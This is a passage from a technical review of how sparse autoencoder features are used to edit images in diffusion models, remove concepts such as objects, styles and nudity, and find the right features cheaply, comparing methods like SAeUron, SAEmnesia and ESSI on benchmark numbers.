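Each test transfers features from one run of four-step SDXL Turbo to another:

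1. The program generates one image from the original prompt and one from the edit prompt, starting from the same noise. It records the features inside the relevant masks, such as the outlines of the bunny and the pig, in all four blocks.
2. It averages each feature's value over the masked positions and the denoising steps, then ranks the features by how much their share of the total differs between the two images.
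3. It runs the original prompt again from the same noise. This time it adds the features that were more prominent in the edit image and, in most categories, subtracts those that were more prominent in the original.

The ranking score for a feature is

$$\gamma = \frac{s^{\text{edit}}}{\sum s^{\text{edit}}} - \frac{s^{\text{orig}}}{\sum s^{\text{orig}}} ,$$

where $s$ is the feature's average value and each sum runs over the features. A feature that supplies 6 percent of the total activation inside the pig and 1 percent inside the bunny scores 0.05.

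Deletion needs a different procedure because the edit image has no object to copy. The program compares the unwanted object with its background in the original image. Inside the object's outline, it then subtracts the object's most characteristic features and adds those of the background.

Surkov and colleagues varied the number of features and the strength, and scored every result in two ways. CLIP similarity to the edit prompt shows whether the picture moved toward the requested change. LPIPS distance from the original image shows how much the picture changed overall. To calculate LPIPS, a program passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the activations:

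$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\|w_l\odot\big(a^l_{ij}(x)-a^l_{ij}(y)\big)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $a^l_{ij}$ is the activation at one position of layer $l$, rescaled to length 1, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer's grid. The weights $w_l$ come from fitting the measure to human judgments of which images look alike, so LPIPS is less sensitive than a pixel comparison to small shifts that people hardly notice.

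Neither score is enough alone, because an edit that does nothing has a perfect LPIPS of 0, and one that replaces the whole picture can have a high CLIP similarity. The team therefore plots one against the other and compares the methods' CLIP similarity at a given LPIPS distance. However, LPIPS covers the whole image, so it counts the requested change as well as any damage and can't show whether a change stayed inside the mask.

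### Features, neurons and raw activations

The team compared its best SAEs to two baselines. The first transfers individual neurons. Each block has 51,200 of them, ten times the number of features. The program rescales the neurons so that those from different layers are comparable, then ranks them by the absolute size of the difference, because their values can be negative. The second baseline adds the block's whole update from the edit run inside the mask and subtracts the whole update from the original run, with strength as the only setting.

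SAE features gave a higher CLIP similarity at the same LPIPS distance in every category except object deletion, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. This is likely because the third run still uses the original prompt. In the lion example, that prompt still includes a laptop, while the edit suppresses the laptop in only one place.

Surkov and colleagues also note that the raw-activation baseline is "highly effective". Much of this follows from how the transfer is calculated. At strength 1, raw transfer adds $h_{\text{edit}} - h_{\text{orig}}$ wherever the two masks overlap. Transferring every SAE feature adds $h'_{\text{edit}} - h'_{\text{orig}}$, the same difference calculated from reconstructions. So as the number of features grows, the SAE edit approaches the raw one, apart from the reconstruction error, which the team also observed in its results.

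The dictionary thus lets an editor select among effects that are all available from the raw activations. Raw transfer copies everything inside the mask, including pose, lighting and texture, while the dictionary lets the editor transfer only a few features. This is probably why SAE features do better when only a small change to the picture is allowed.

Every test in RIEBench has a second image, made from the same noise, that already shows the requested change. Someone with a working edit prompt could simply use that image. A dictionary should help most when no such image exists, because an editor can store a feature direction and add it to any picture, but RIEBench does not test this case. Xu and colleagues give some evidence that a single direction can be enough. In their tests, one decoder direction chosen from a text description achieved up to 86 percent of the gain of a baseline that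 used activations from both the source and target images.

An editor could also get a reusable direction without an SAE, by averaging the raw difference over many pairs of images and storing the result. RIEBench doesn't include this baseline. An averaged direction may work as well for someone who wants only one well-defined edit, and it doesn't require training a dictionary. The case for an SAE is stronger when users want many different edits or want to find out what they could change.

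### Steering through the text encoder

An editor can also change the prompt's vectors once, before denoising begins, without modifying the denoiser. The editor then doesn't have to choose which block to modify, and the method works with both U-Nets and transformers.

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained TopK SAEs on vectors from late layers of text encoders. A user types a concept, such as "minimalist", and the program encodes the phrase to get vectors $x_C$. It then changes the prompt's vectors $x$ to

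$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\text{ENC}(x_C)\big) ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength. This adds all the features that the phrase activates, so nobody has to find or name a particular one. The user also doesn't learn which features produced the effect.

With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit raised the average time per image from 3.02 to 3.16 seconds. In example images, raising $\lambda$ made a landscape more minimalist, and the phrase "full shot" turned a close-up of a dog into a view of its whole body. A dictionary trained on about 4,700 prompts from a safety test set could also steer weather and lighting, probably because some of those prompts mention them. Kim and Ghadiyaram show these style edits only as examples, while their measurements concern the removal of unsafe content.

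They also argue that one dictionary can serve several generators, since many models share a small number of text encoders. This is plausible, but their dictionaries for Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL Turbo and FLUX differ in size and in the encoders they cover, so their results don't test the claim directly.

The main drawback is the loss of spatial control. Each vector in the prompt belongs to a word or part of a word, not a fixed place in the image, so the user can't paint a mask to choose where the change appears. Cross-attention determines the location instead. Kim and Ghadiyaram leave editing selected regions to future work. They also report that high strengths can alter an object's identity. For example, when they added winter to a picture of a tree with a bench, the style of the bench changed.

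Choosing which words to edit restores some control. Ekin and Gandelsman have a language model pick the relevant words, such as "man" for a smile, and change only their vectors. The edited images' distance from the originals under DreamSim, another perceptual metric, was 0.34 when they changed every vector and 0.20 when they changed only the chosen ones. Edit success, as judged by a vision-language model, fell only from 0.44 to 0.38. This method helps when the prompt has a separate word for the thing to change, but it can't single out the left half of a wall.

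Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, steered with one text-encoder feature at a time. They added the feature's direction to the prompt's vectors and subtracted it from the negative prompt's vectors, much as Surkov and colleagues did with the denoiser's two passes. To find useful features, they kept those active on nouns, adjectives and adverbs in captions, about 10 percent of the total. They then generated four images with and without each feature and had a vision-language model name the difference. The names included "elderly", "neon" and "desert".

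Olson and colleagues measured a small effect. Across 100 combinations of prompt and feature, steering lowered the images' CLIP similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216. The steered images scored 0.228 against the same prompt with the feature's name added. This gain of 0.012 is a quarter of the 0.048 drop. They don't report how well the unsteered images matched the extended prompt, which would show how much of the gain came from steering. The method was much harder to apply to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, and many of the features they learned there had no clear meaning.

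As with raw activations in the denoiser, it is unclear how much the dictionary contributes. Kim and Ghadiyaram compared their method with adding the concept's own vectors $x_C$ directly. In their examples, this removed unsafe content less completely or damaged the image. They also tried subtracting either the SAE's offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ or its reconstruction error, with similar results. But their full edit equals adding $\lambda x_C$ and subtracting both terms, each multiplied by $\lambda$. The offset may act mainly as an average prompt vector, which one could subtract without an SAE.

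Ekin and Gandelsman used a language model to write contrasting prompts, such as "a smiling person" and "a frowning person", and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors as the direction. On FLUX.1-dev, their method's edit success was 0.38, compared with 0.18 for SAEdit, which finds directions with an SAE trained on text vectors. SAEdit changed the image slightly more smoothly as strength increased and stayed closer to the original, partly because it often failed to make large changes. Their method needs no training and takes about 70 seconds to prepare for each new concept, so it is the simpler choice for an edit the user can already describe in words.

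## Removing a concept, and the damage it can do

Developers may want to prevent an image generator from ever producing certain content, such as nudity or imitations of a living artist's style. Concept removal, which many papers call unlearning or erasure, is harder than a single edit because it has to work for every prompt that asks for the concept and leave all other images unchanged. Most methods fine-tune the trained model's weights. SAE methods instead leave the weights unchanged and suppress the concept's features while the model generates the image.

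### Choosing and suppressing the features

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained two dictionaries on Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for objects and one for styles. They chose a cross-attention block for each by switching off the blocks one at a time. Switching off up.1.1 degraded objects the most, and switching off up.1.2 almost removed the style. Each dictionary has 20,480 features, with an average of 32 active per patch, and covers all 50 denoising steps.

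To find the features for a concept $c$, they compare images that contain it with images that don't. Let $\mu_i(c)$ be the average value of feature $i$ over the first group and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ its average over the second. The score is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)} .$$

This score has the same form as the one RIEBench uses to rank features, but it compares two collections of images instead of two single images. Dividing by the sums prevents features that are active on everything from dominating the ranking. Cywiński and Deja calculate the score separately for each denoising step and select the features above a very high percentile. Most features score close to zero. This selects one feature per style and one to three per object.

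During generation, the program changes the value $f_i$ of each selected feature at every position where it exceeds $\mu_i$, its average over all the validation images:

$$f_i' = \gamma_c\,\mu_i(c)\,f_i .$$

The multiplier $\gamma_c$ is negative. The threshold restricts the edit to patches where the feature is unusually active. The program keeps the SAE's reconstruction error, so the edit amounts to subtracting a multiple of the decoder direction from the original activation.

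Suppose a feature for horses averages 0.5 on images of horses and has a value of 3 at one patch. With the multiplier of −20 that Cywiński and Deja chose for horses, the new value is −20 × 0.5 × 3 = −30. Most of the change from 3 to −30 is past zero, so it pushes the activation in the opposite direction, as the strong suppression did in the sloth example.

A multiplier of −1 worked for all 50 styles. Each object needed its own settings, which Cywiński and Deja found by trying combinations of percentile and multiplier on validation images. The chosen multipliers ranged from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats. Some may be large partly because the program edits both passes of classifier-free guidance, which weakens the effect.

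### Measuring removal and damage

Cywiński and Deja tested the method on the benchmark from *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), which covers 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. It comes with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on them and with classifiers that name the object and style in an image. When a method removes one concept, it should preserve all the others, both in the same group and in the other one. Three measures follow from this:

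- **Unlearning accuracy** is the share of images, generated from prompts that ask for the removed concept, in which the classifier does not recognize it.
- **In-domain retention** is the share of images of other concepts in the same group that the classifier still names correctly. After the removal of cats, this covers dogs, towers and the other objects.
- **Cross-domain retention** is the same share for the other group. After the removal of cats, it shows whether the styles survive.

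None of these measures checks whether a picture looks right. If an edit turns a cat into a gray smear, the classifier no longer finds a cat, and the image counts as a successful removal.

The table compares SAeUron with two methods that fine-tune the generator. ESD trains the generator to steer away from the concept, and SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for that concept. All values are percentages.

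| Target | Method | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retention | Cross-domain retention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Styles | ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| Styles | SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 90.6 |
| Objects | SAeUron | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 | 83.7 |
| Objects | ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 64.1 |
| Objects | SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |

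SAeUron had the highest average of the ten methods compared for removing styles and the second highest for removing objects, well behind SalUn. Its weakest result was a cross-domain retention of 76.8 percent, which means that removing an object often made the style unrecognizable too. The strength of the object edits is a likely cause, since style removal used a multiplier of −1 and didn't have this problem.

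SAeUron has practical advantages over fine-tuning. One dictionary works for every concept in its group, while the fine-tuning methods train a new model for each removal. SAeUron needed 2.8 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 30.8 for SalUn. Users can also inspect the selected features before suppressing them. However, SAeUron is less reliable for concepts the dictionary wasn't trained on. When Cywiński and Deja trained a dictionary on only half of the styles, SAeUron removed those styles in 99.8 percent of images but removed the unseen styles in only 51 percent.

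### Tying each concept to one feature

An SAE can spread a concept over several features, which researchers call feature splitting. Removing the concept then requires searching for the right combination. To address this, *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) adds labels to SAE training. The labels come from the prompts, so every activation from a picture of a bear in a cartoon style is labeled "bears" and "cartoon".

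They start with a dictionary trained in the ordinary way and assign each of the 70 concepts to the feature with the highest SAeUron score. Training then continues with a new term in the loss, averaged over the concepts $c$ that are present:

$$L_{\text{assign}} = -\log \sigma(v_{c}) .$$

Here $v_c$ is the value of the assigned feature before the TopK rule, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A feature with a value of 0 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a value of 3 adds 0.05, so training makes the assigned feature more active when its concept is present. A second term penalizes object and style features for being active together, and a third keeps all feature values small.

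The labels don't indicate where in an image the concept appears. A background patch in a picture of a bear is also labeled "bears", and only the reconstruction and sparsity terms discourage the feature from being active there.

After this training, the score of the top feature for flowers rose from 0.017 to 0.040. Using one feature per concept leaves only the multiplier to choose, which takes seven trials per concept instead of the 210 needed for a full search over multipliers and numbers of features. The chosen multipliers were also smaller in magnitude, averaging −6.6 instead of −21.

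Cassano and colleagues also reran SAeUron with its public code and got an average of 82.3 percent for objects, close to the original result. But some of the multipliers differed greatly, with the rerun using −15 instead of −1 for jellyfish and −30 instead of −5 for statues. The search therefore doesn't seem to identify one clearly best setting.

On the same test, SAEmnesia averaged 91.5 percent, with gains in all three measures. Its advantage was larger when the team removed nine objects at once, with an unlearning accuracy of 92 percent compared with 64 percent for SAeUron. But both methods badly damaged the concepts that should have stayed. Average retention was only 61 percent for SAEmnesia and 48 percent for SAeUron.

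**Guided SAEs** follow a similar idea. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, condition features on labeled concepts during training. They developed the method for language models and tested it on toxicity, writing style and private attributes. Cassano and colleagues later adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it averaged 89.9 percent for objects. Retention was above 95 percent in both groups, but unlearning accuracy was only 78 percent. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also uses labels, but it leaves a concept spread over many features and trains the SAE so that different concepts activate clearly different patterns of features.

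Labels are easy to get on UnlearnCanvas because the researchers write the prompts. Real captions are less reliable, and somebody has to decide in advance which concepts matter. The 20,000 or so features without labels in a SAEmnesia dictionary can still represent anything, so a user can explore them as before, but they don't benefit from the supervision. With a dictionary trained on half of the styles, SAEmnesia removed the unseen styles in 53 percent of images, hardly more than the 51 percent for SAeUron. The labels therefore add little to an open-ended search through a model.

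Similar concepts also still interfere with each other. In the original SAeUron dictionary, cats and dogs shared the same most active feature at ten denoising steps, and the main version of SAEmnesia did not reduce that number. Its loss separates objects from styles but not one object from another. The team also expects problems with very large vocabularies, such as 20,000 concepts, where assigning one feature to each concept may no longer be stable.

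Nudity was an exception to the one-feature-per-concept rule. On a standard set of 4,703 prompts, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in images from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAEmnesia reduced the count to 47 with one feature and to 9 with two. SAeUron reduced it to 18 but had to suppress 205 features.

### Activations outside the normal range

All these results rely on classifiers and detectors, which do not show how the edited pictures look. Several of the same researchers examined the pictures themselves in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026). They tested three dictionaries for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SAeUron, SAEmnesia and a guided SAE) and the SDXL Turbo dictionary that Surkov and colleagues trained on block up.0.1.

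First they generated one image of each object and recorded the activations at every patch, with and without the removal edit. Then they measured how many of the edited activations fell outside the distribution of the unedited ones. These are the results for the median multiplier of each method:

| Dictionary | Single numbers outside the original distribution | Vector lengths outside the original distribution |
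|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% |
| Guided SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% |

In the unedited model, most vectors had a length of around 100. After the edits, some reached 1,000. The later layers of the denoiser were not trained on such inputs, so they may not process them correctly.

Reconstruction error can't be the main cause of the abnormal vector lengths. For the guided SAE and the SDXL Turbo dictionary, the team avoided reconstruction by adding a multiple of the decoder direction to the original activation, and nearly all the edited vectors still had abnormal lengths. The size of the added vector is a better explanation.

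To measure the visible damage, Cassano and colleagues used Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to label images as good or bad. An image counted as bad if it had a large patch that clashed with its surroundings, was mostly one flat color, or showed a ghostly outline on an empty background. The model labeled 57 percent of the images edited with SAeUron as bad, compared with 2 percent of unedited images from the same generator. The rate was 50 percent for SAEmnesia and 43 percent for the guided SAE. For SDXL Turbo, it was 61 percent for edited images and 1 percent for unedited ones.

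The good scores for nudity removal come from a detector finding few body parts in the edited images. With SAEmnesia, 98 percent of the edited images contained artifacts, so a low count is little evidence that the generator can still produce a normal picture without nudity.

### Replacing patches instead of pushing features

The alternative that Cassano and colleagues propose uses the same features only to find the object. At each denoising step, the program marks every patch where at least one of the concept's features is above its average. It extends the marked area by one patch in each direction. Then it overwrites the activation at each marked position with one from a random unmarked position in the same image:

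$$\tilde h_{ij} = \begin{cases} h_{i'j'} & \text{if } (i,j) \text{ is marked} \\ h_{ij} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $(i',j')$ is the random unmarked position. In a picture of a horse in a field, the program fills the horse's area with activations from the grass and sky, and the remaining denoising steps turn them into a coherent background. Every activation comes from the generator itself, so its values stay in the normal range, and there is no multiplier to choose.

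| Dictionary | Edit | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retention | Cross-domain retention | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | multiplier | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron | patches | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | multiplier | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia | patches | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 15.5 |
| Guided SAE | multiplier | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 43.1 |
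| Guided SAE | patches | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo | multiplier | 13.9 | 85.6 | – | 61.0 |
| SDXL Turbo | patches | 14.4 | 86.1 | – | 8.0 |

Replacing patches cut the artifact rate in every case, and SAeUron's fell from 57 to 16.3 percent. Cross-domain retention rose by 12 points for SAeUron and 9 for SAEmnesia, which suggests that the strong multipliers had been destroying the style. Unlearning accuracy fell slightly for both. With the guided SAE, the three benchmark measures averaged 95.3 percent, just above SalUn's 94.3 percent.

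Without the extra margin around the object, unlearning accuracy with the SAeUron dictionary was only 49 percent, although cross-domain retention reached 98 percent. Information about an object spreads into neighboring patches, and the generator can apparently rebuild the object from what remains there. This may also be why, in a test with SAEmnesia, replacing patches with random ones removed the object in 78 percent of images, while using the nearest unmarked patch removed it in 60 percent.

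The improvement varied greatly between objects. With SAeUron, the artifact rate fell from 98 to 4 percent for birds, from 75 to 6 percent for bears and from 88 to 28 percent for cats. For dogs it fell only from 57 to 53 percent, and for humans it stayed at 31 percent. The team attributes such differences to how well the dictionary detects each object. If the features miss part of a dog or mark too much of the image, filling the marked area better can't help much.

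Human judgments support the main result. In one study, 18 people looked for artifacts in 150 images. By majority vote, they found artifacts in none of the unedited images, 91 percent of those edited with SAEmnesia and 10 percent of those with replaced patches. For the same images, Qwen2-VL found artifacts in 10, 40 and 14 percent, respectively. Qwen2-VL therefore seems to underestimate the damage from multipliers, and the true benefit of replacement may be larger than the table shows.

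In the second study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's two kinds of edit on 47 pairs of images. They preferred the replaced patches in 885 of 1,183 judgments and the multiplier in 42. The other 256 were ties, including 231 votes (about a fifth of all judgments) that both images were bad.

Hostile prompts that aim to bring a removed object back weakened both SAeUron and SAEmnesia considerably, with either kind of edit.

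### Weak removal on SDXL Turbo

On SDXL Turbo, neither edit removed much. An unlearning accuracy of 14 percent may mean that the edits removed nothing, because the classifier also failed to recognize about 14 percent of the objects that were supposed to stay. The multiplier damaged 61 percent of the images with almost no benefit. Replacing patches avoided most of the damage but still left the objects in place.

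In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano and colleagues report that supervised training raised unlearning accuracy on SDXL Turbo to 64 percent, but in-domain retention fell to 45 percent, so most of the other objects became unrecognizable too. The researchers warn that the classifiers were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and are less reliable on images from another generator.

The choice of block is probably part of the problem. Surkov and colleagues found that up.0.1 mainly affects color and texture, so removing an object there is unlikely to work. When Baker applied SAeUron's feature selection to down.2.1 and retrained the classifiers on SDXL Turbo images, unlearning accuracy reached 94 percent with 98 percent in-domain retention. The weak result is therefore due more to that block and those classifiers than to SDXL Turbo.

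### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Cassano and colleagues conclude that features detect concepts well but control them poorly. The evidence for detection is strong. Cywiński and Deja trained a simple classifier to name the object in an image from the values of the selected features, about two per object. They took these values from the pass without a prompt so that the classifier couldn't rely on the text. It was accurate at most denoising steps. The features' heat maps also lined up closely with the objects.

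A feature can detect a concept if it is more active where the concept is present than elsewhere. To control the concept, moving the activation along the feature's decoder direction must also produce something that the later layers process as a normal picture without the concept. SAE training never tests this, since it only rewards accurate reconstruction of naturally occurring activations. Feature values in those reconstructions are never negative, so a value of −30 corresponds to nothing in the training data.

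The comparison between the two edits doesn't completely isolate this difference because patch replacement also covers a wider area, and it removed far fewer objects without the extra margin. A cleaner experiment would apply the multiplier to the same enlarged area. It would also test setting the features to zero, which the searches leave out because their weakest setting is −1.

The artifact tests also cover only the removal of objects and nudity. For styles, SAeUron got its best results with a single feature and a multiplier of −1, with hardly any loss of other concepts. Gentler edits may help with objects as well. When Cassano and colleagues made example pictures for *SAEmnesia*, they used a multiplier of −1 and edited only the last 25 denoising steps, which reduced artifacts. The failure therefore seems to come from strong edits rather than from every use of a decoder direction.

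Patch replacement can't introduce anything that isn't already in the image. It is also poorly suited to a style that fills the whole picture, because there would be no clean patches to copy and the program would fill the positions with random noise instead. For removing an object, though, current evidence favors replacement over a multiplier.

There is a similar dispute in research on language models. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can make a model write about a given concept while still following instructions in fluent English. On this benchmark, SAEs did worse than simple baselines at both detecting concepts and steering.

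Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poorly chosen features explain much of that result. They matched features to the topic tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several of the forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA fine-tuning, one of the baselines that had beaten SAEs. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better. As with SAEmnesia, labels made the features more useful for control. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe feature steering as a form of damage to the model, and consider it better suited to research than to products.

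## Finding the features for a named concept at lower cost

People who edit images or block unwanted content usually start with a named concept. They may want to add a beard or stop a generator from drawing horses, and they need to know which of several thousand features to change. Captioning every feature in the dictionary is an indirect way to find out. Most of the captions describe features nobody will look up, and a caption describes the images that activate a feature rather than what happens when someone suppresses it. The concept-to-feature task is to search for the features directly, without captions.

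That search can also take a lot of computation. SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja's removal method, ranks features with little computation, but choosing how many to suppress, and how strongly, requires generating images at each setting. Baker reran it on SDXL Turbo with eight feature counts and seven strengths. Each of the 56 combinations takes 980 images, so the search takes 54,880 images and about 250 quadrillion arithmetic operations for one object, and it has to be repeated for each new object.

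### Testing edits without generating images

Baker's method, Efficient Semantic Sparse Identification (ESSI), replaces the trial images with small classifiers. It uses the SDXL Turbo dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues. For a concept such as horses, it works as follows:

1. It generates 25 images from templates such as "a horse in the jungle", with one denoising step each, and records the activations of one block, normally down.2.1.
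2. SAM 3, a segmentation model that accepts text, outlines the horse. A position on the grid counts as horse if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline.
3. ESSI ranks the features with SAeUron's score, but averages their values only inside the outlines. The score then compares horses with other objects and ignores the jungle behind them.
4. It finds the smallest set of top-ranked features that can still tell horse from background.
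5. It sets the strength for removing horses, and separately the strength for inserting them into other pictures.

Step 4 relies on a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe has to separate positions inside the outline from positions outside it. Both kinds come from the same images, so it can't rely on the prompt or the style. Baker trains one probe on all the features, then looks for the smallest number $k$ of top-ranked features that keeps 95 percent of its accuracy:

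$$k = \min\{\,k \le 64 : \text{acc}(\text{top } k) \ge 0.95\,\text{acc}(\text{all})\,\}.$$

If the full probe is 96 percent accurate, the target is 91.2 percent. ESSI uses binary search to find the smallest set of features that reaches the target. It first tries about half of the 64 candidates, then a smaller set if that one reaches the target or a larger set if it doesn't. The search takes about six probes instead of 64, but it assumes that adding features never lowers accuracy.

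To choose the removal strength, ESSI trains another probe on the block's raw activations. This probe can detect horses even through features that ESSI didn't select. The removal edit multiplies each selected feature by a negative number $\gamma$ and by the feature's average value, much as in SAeUron. ESSI applies the edit to stored activations, which needs only arithmetic, and searches between 0 and −50 for the weakest $\gamma$ at which the probe still detects a horse in at most 5 percent of the positions where it did before. Halving the range twelve times determines $\gamma$ to within about 0.01.

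Insertion works similarly. ESSI adds the selected decoder directions to stored activations inside the outline of another object, such as a bear, and raises the strength until a probe classifies 95 percent of those positions as horse. Finding each of the two strengths takes 104 billion operations, less than half a percent of the number needed to select the features.

### Nine thousand times cheaper, or eight

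Baker compared ESSI with SAeUron, CASL and two sparse-probing methods from research on language models. Sparse probing means looking for a classifier that needs only a few inputs. Adaptive thresholding starts with 64 features, trains a probe, keeps the 32 with the largest weights and repeats this with smaller and smaller sets. Optimal sparse probing looks for the best set of each size from eight down to one. Its 50 candidate features give 537 million possible sets of eight, so it uses an optimization program that can rule out most of them without trying them.

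The test covers the 20 objects from UnlearnCanvas and uses classifiers retrained on SDXL Turbo images. The removal score is the average of unlearning accuracy and in-domain retention. An edit that changes nothing scores 50, because its unlearning accuracy is 0 and its retention is 100.

For insertion, Baker uses the Editing Precision Ratio from *CASL*, the average change in the classifier's raw score for the target divided by the average change in its scores for everything else:

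$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\text{average } |\Delta\,\text{score of target}|}{\text{average } |\Delta\,\text{score of other classes}|}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the edit affected the target no more than the other classes. These are the results for down.2.1:

| Features selected by | Strength set by | Operations per concept (trillions) | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retention | Removal score | Insertion ratio |
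|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | probe | 27.9 | 67.6 | 99.0 | 83.3 | 1.99 |
| Adaptive thresholding | probe | 27.9 | 66.8 | 99.2 | 83.0 | 2.48 |
| Optimal sparse probing | probe | 28.0 | 67.8 | 98.1 | 83.0 | 1.86 |
| CASL | probe | 56,300 | 28.5 | 72.2 | 50.3 | 0.54 |
| SAeUron | probe | 250,000 | 72.2 | 97.8 | 85.0 | 2.59 |
| ESSI | image search | 30,600 | 82.7 | 99.5 | 91.1 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | image search | 30,600 | 69.4 | 99.6 | 84.5 | 2.52 |
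| Optimal sparse probing | image search | 30,600 | 61.5 | 99.3 | 80.4 | 1.88 |
| CASL | image search | 78,600 | 19.1 | 81.2 | 50.2 | 0.51 |
| SAeUron | image search | 250,000 | 93.7 | 98.3 | 96.0 | 2.48 |

Selecting features takes 27.8 trillion operations with ESSI, 56.3 quadrillion with CASL and 250 quadrillion with SAeUron. Baker therefore describes ESSI as roughly 9,000 times cheaper than SAeUron and 2,000 times cheaper than CASL. However, ESSI's best scores, 91.1 for removal and 2.64 for insertion, come from a strength that Baker found by generating images, which takes another 30.6 quadrillion operations. In trillions, the two comparisons with SAeUron are:

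$$\frac{250{,}000}{27.8 + 0.1} \approx 9{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{250{,}000}{27.8 + 30{,}600} \approx 8.2 .$$

The saving is about 9,000-fold for a removal score of 83.3 and about eightfold for a score of 91.1. The second saving is about eightfold because SAeUron tries eight numbers of features at each of seven strengths, while ESSI already has its features and tries only the seven strengths. Even with the image search, ESSI scores below SAeUron's 96.0 for removal, though it does slightly better at insertion.

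The operation count for ESSI may also be too low. It is 1.1 trillion for each of the concept's 25 images, while the image searches take about 4.5 trillion per image, so it seems to omit most of the computation for generating the images. Adding 4.5 trillion operations per image would raise ESSI's total to about 140 trillion, but SAeUron would still need about 1,800 times as many. The eightfold figure would barely change.

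The three probing methods use almost the same amount of compute, so the saving comes from avoiding trial images, not from how ESSI ranks features. ESSI's advantage is in removal with a searched strength, where it scores 6.6 points higher than adaptive thresholding. With probe-set strengths, the three are practically tied for removal, and adaptive thresholding is better at insertion.

### Why a probe can pick the wrong features

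The scores behind these averages differed widely between objects. With probe-set strengths, ESSI scored 100 for frogs, butterflies, jellyfish and waterfalls, but only 50 or 51 for birds, the sea and people, which is hardly better than making no edit.

For birds and the sea, the problem was the strength. When Baker reused the removal strength for insertion, the insertion ratio for both was exactly 0, which implies that the removal strength was also 0. Setting the features to zero stopped the probe from detecting birds, but nearly all the final images still showed them. The probe checks only one block, and Baker notes that later blocks and the prompt can restore the concept. Choosing the strength by image search raised the score to 99.5 for birds and 88 for the sea.

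The image search made no difference for the concept "people". ESSI stayed at 51, while SAeUron reached 87 with the same dictionary. The dictionary therefore contained suitable features, but ESSI selected the wrong ones or too few, possibly because detecting a concept can take fewer features than removing it. If three similar features all respond to people, the probe needs only one of them, so ESSI may select that one and leave the other two active. SAeUron chooses the number of features based on the resulting images, which can show when some are missing.

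An accuracy target is also easy to meet for small objects. If an object covers 10 percent of the positions, a probe that always predicts "background" never detects the object but is right 90 percent of the time. It would meet ESSI's target whenever the full probe's accuracy is below 94.7 percent.

Research on language models supports the concern about similar features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested the common practice of steering with the 100 highest-ranked features. They kept the top 50 and replaced the rest with a random sample from ranks 50 to 150. In some of the 32 runs, the mixed set steered better than the original top 100.

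They attribute this partly to feature splitting, where some of the features that share a concept rank high and others rank low. To address it, they add the nearest neighbors of each top feature, measured by the cosine between decoder directions, and give less weight to more distant neighbors. This raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. A similar step could be added to ESSI with little extra computation, but the gains in language models were mostly small.

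The choice of block matters at least as much as the choice of method. With searched strengths, the removal scores were:

| Method | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 91.1 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 75.6 |
| SAeUron | 96.0 | 81.1 | 94.2 | 79.8 |

ESSI does not include a way to select the block. Running the probe version on all four blocks would still take little compute, but the probes are applied to one block at a time, so their results may not show which block controls the finished image best.

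The insertion ratio is a weaker measure than the removal score. It uses absolute changes, so an edit that makes the target less recognizable can also get a high ratio. It also counts the loss of the original object as a side effect, even though turning a bear into a sandwich should remove the bear. Baker did not check the edited pictures for the artifacts that Cassano and colleagues found after strong removal edits.

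### Learning which features produce a concept

ESSI looks for features that detect a concept, while CASL (Concept-Aligned Sparse Latents) tries to learn which ones can produce it. After training an SAE at the U-Net's bottleneck, *CASL* trains a linear map for each concept that turns the feature values $z$ into a change to the activation:

$$\Delta h = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta .$$

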